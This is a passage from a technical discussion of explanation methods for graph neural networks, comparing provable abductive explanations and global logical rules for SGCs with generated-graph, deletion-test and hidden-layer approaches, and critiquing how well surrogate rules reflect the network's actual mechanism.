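When the network is linear, some explanations can be proved correct. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, explain an SGC that classifies papers by the words in them and in nearby papers. For each prediction, they look for a set of words, all of them needed, that guarantees the predicted class whichever other words are removed.

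In an SGC, word $j$ in paper $u$ adds a fixed amount to the lead of the predicted class $c^*$ over a rival $c'$ at node $v$:

$$\delta_{uj}=(P^K)_{vu}\,(\Theta_{jc^*}-\Theta_{jc'})$$

where $K$ is the number of propagation steps. In the worst case, every word outside the set that helps the predicted class disappears, and every word that hurts it stays. The set is sufficient if the lead is still not negative against any rival. Starting from all the words, the method tries to remove each one in turn and puts it back only if the condition fails.

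Suppose four words contribute 5, 3, 1 and −2 to the lead over the only rival. If the method tries to remove them in this order, it keeps only the word that contributes 3, since 3 − 2 is still positive. If it tries to remove that word first, it keeps only the word that contributes 5. Both sets satisfy the definition, so an explanation can omit the most influential word. The guarantee covers only the removal of words, so adding a new word to a paper could still change the prediction.

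To obtain general rules, Cavalcante and Rocha record which words occur in each node's explanation and how many steps away they are, then train a decision tree to predict the network's class from this record. They compare the result with LogicXGNN at the same maximum tree depth:

| Dataset | Agreement, new method | Rules | Agreement, LogicXGNN | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
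| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

The new rules are fewer and agree better with the network on all three citation datasets. Ten of them cover 79.8% of the papers in Cora, although rules for that dataset average about eight conditions each. However, Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the proof does not apply to the global rules.

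A more serious problem with the agreement figures is that the tree's input already depends on the answer it has to predict, because a word enters the record only if it helps to preserve the class that the network predicted. Applying a rule to a new paper therefore requires running the network and computing the explanation first. The rules summarise explanations but cannot replace the network, and 90.7% probably overstates how well a person could predict the network's output from the text and links alone.

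A condition that requires a feature to be absent, such as "no neighbour contributes the word 'neuron'", is ambiguous, because it can hold either when no neighbour contains the word or when the deletion procedure happened to discard it.

Cavalcante and Rocha suggest extending the method to other GNNs by first distilling them into an SGC, as Pereira and colleagues do. The errors from distilling the network and from fitting the rules can then add up. If the SGC agrees with the original network on 90% of nodes and the rules agree with the SGC on 90.7%, the rules could agree with the original network on as few as 80.7%. The proof for individual nodes would apply to the SGC, not to the original network.

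### Rules compared with generated graphs

The rule "positive if A or B, otherwise negative" completely describes the two-motif classifier, which no single generated graph can do. Kamal and colleagues make this objection to XGNN, calling it unrealistic to assume that a single graph can explain a complex class. Rules are even more useful for a class that the network predicts by default, because no graph can show the condition "neither A nor B", which is easy to write as a rule.

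Anyone can also test a rule on new data, because it predicts a class for every graph it covers. A generated graph cannot be tested this way until someone works out which of its properties matter.

However, a rule can use only the predicates its method defines. If the network responds to the share of nitro groups in a molecule, rules about whether certain neighbourhoods are present can only approximate that relationship. Rule extractors also work from the dataset, so unlike generators, they cannot discover structures that the network would respond to but that never occur in the data.

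### Agreement in output and agreement in mechanism

The main objection to all these surrogates is that two models can make the same predictions in different ways. If features A and B always occur together, rules about A and rules about B will match the network equally well, and the decision tree's choice between them is arbitrary.

A rule can agree with a network on most graphs without containing any information about how the network works. If a network is 90% accurate, a rule that reproduces the true labels agrees with it 90% of the time but predicts none of its mistakes. Two better tests are to measure agreement on the graphs that the network misclassifies and to compare the rule with rules that the same method learns from the true labels.

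To predict the network's outputs on similar molecules, any rule that reliably matches them is enough. But repairing the network, or knowing how it will behave when A and B stop occurring together, requires knowing which rule the network uses.

Changing the graph can help answer that question. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* presents the model *GraphOracle* along with a test that masks the subgraphs that supposedly matter most for a class and checks whether the predictions change. The paper applied this test to ProtGNN and PGIB, two networks that learn typical subgraphs for each class during training. Masking these subgraphs had little effect, which suggests that the predictions did not depend on them. As with other deletion tests, interchangeable motifs and unfamiliar graphs can make the results hard to interpret.

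TreeX's ablations look similar but test the reconstruction rather than the original network. Lu and colleagues remove a rule and recompute the reconstructed logits. Removing a top-ranked rule lowers the logit of the predicted class, so they conclude that the rules are functional units. They are functional units of the reconstruction, since the original network pools node vectors and contains no rules to remove. Showing that the original network relies on the same evidence would require changing the corresponding subgraphs and comparing its response with the one predicted from the rules.

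The network's hidden layers are another source of evidence. Kamal and colleagues build on INSIDE-GNN, a method that records which positions in each node's vector are active, meaning above zero. It searches for groups of positions that are active together in many graphs of one predicted class and few of the other. To show what such a group responds to, Kamal and colleagues take the graphs that activate it, choose the one with the smallest average distance to the others, and search that graph for the part that activates the group most strongly.

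Such a group exists inside the network, unlike a rule fitted to the network's outputs. But its activity might accompany the prediction without affecting it, because later layers could ignore the group. Setting the group's activity to zero and running the remaining layers would test whether they do, although this can create internal values that never occurred in training.

The most direct test uses graphs designed to separate two explanations, as Wang and Shen did by attaching decoys to thousands of base graphs. A generator could automate the search for such graphs by maximising the disagreement between the network and a set of rules. It would have to stay close to the data, since almost any rules will fail on some impossible molecule. Each realistic graph on which the network and the rules disagree is a counterexample to the rules, and comparing it with similar graphs on which they agree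 can show which of their conditions is wrong.
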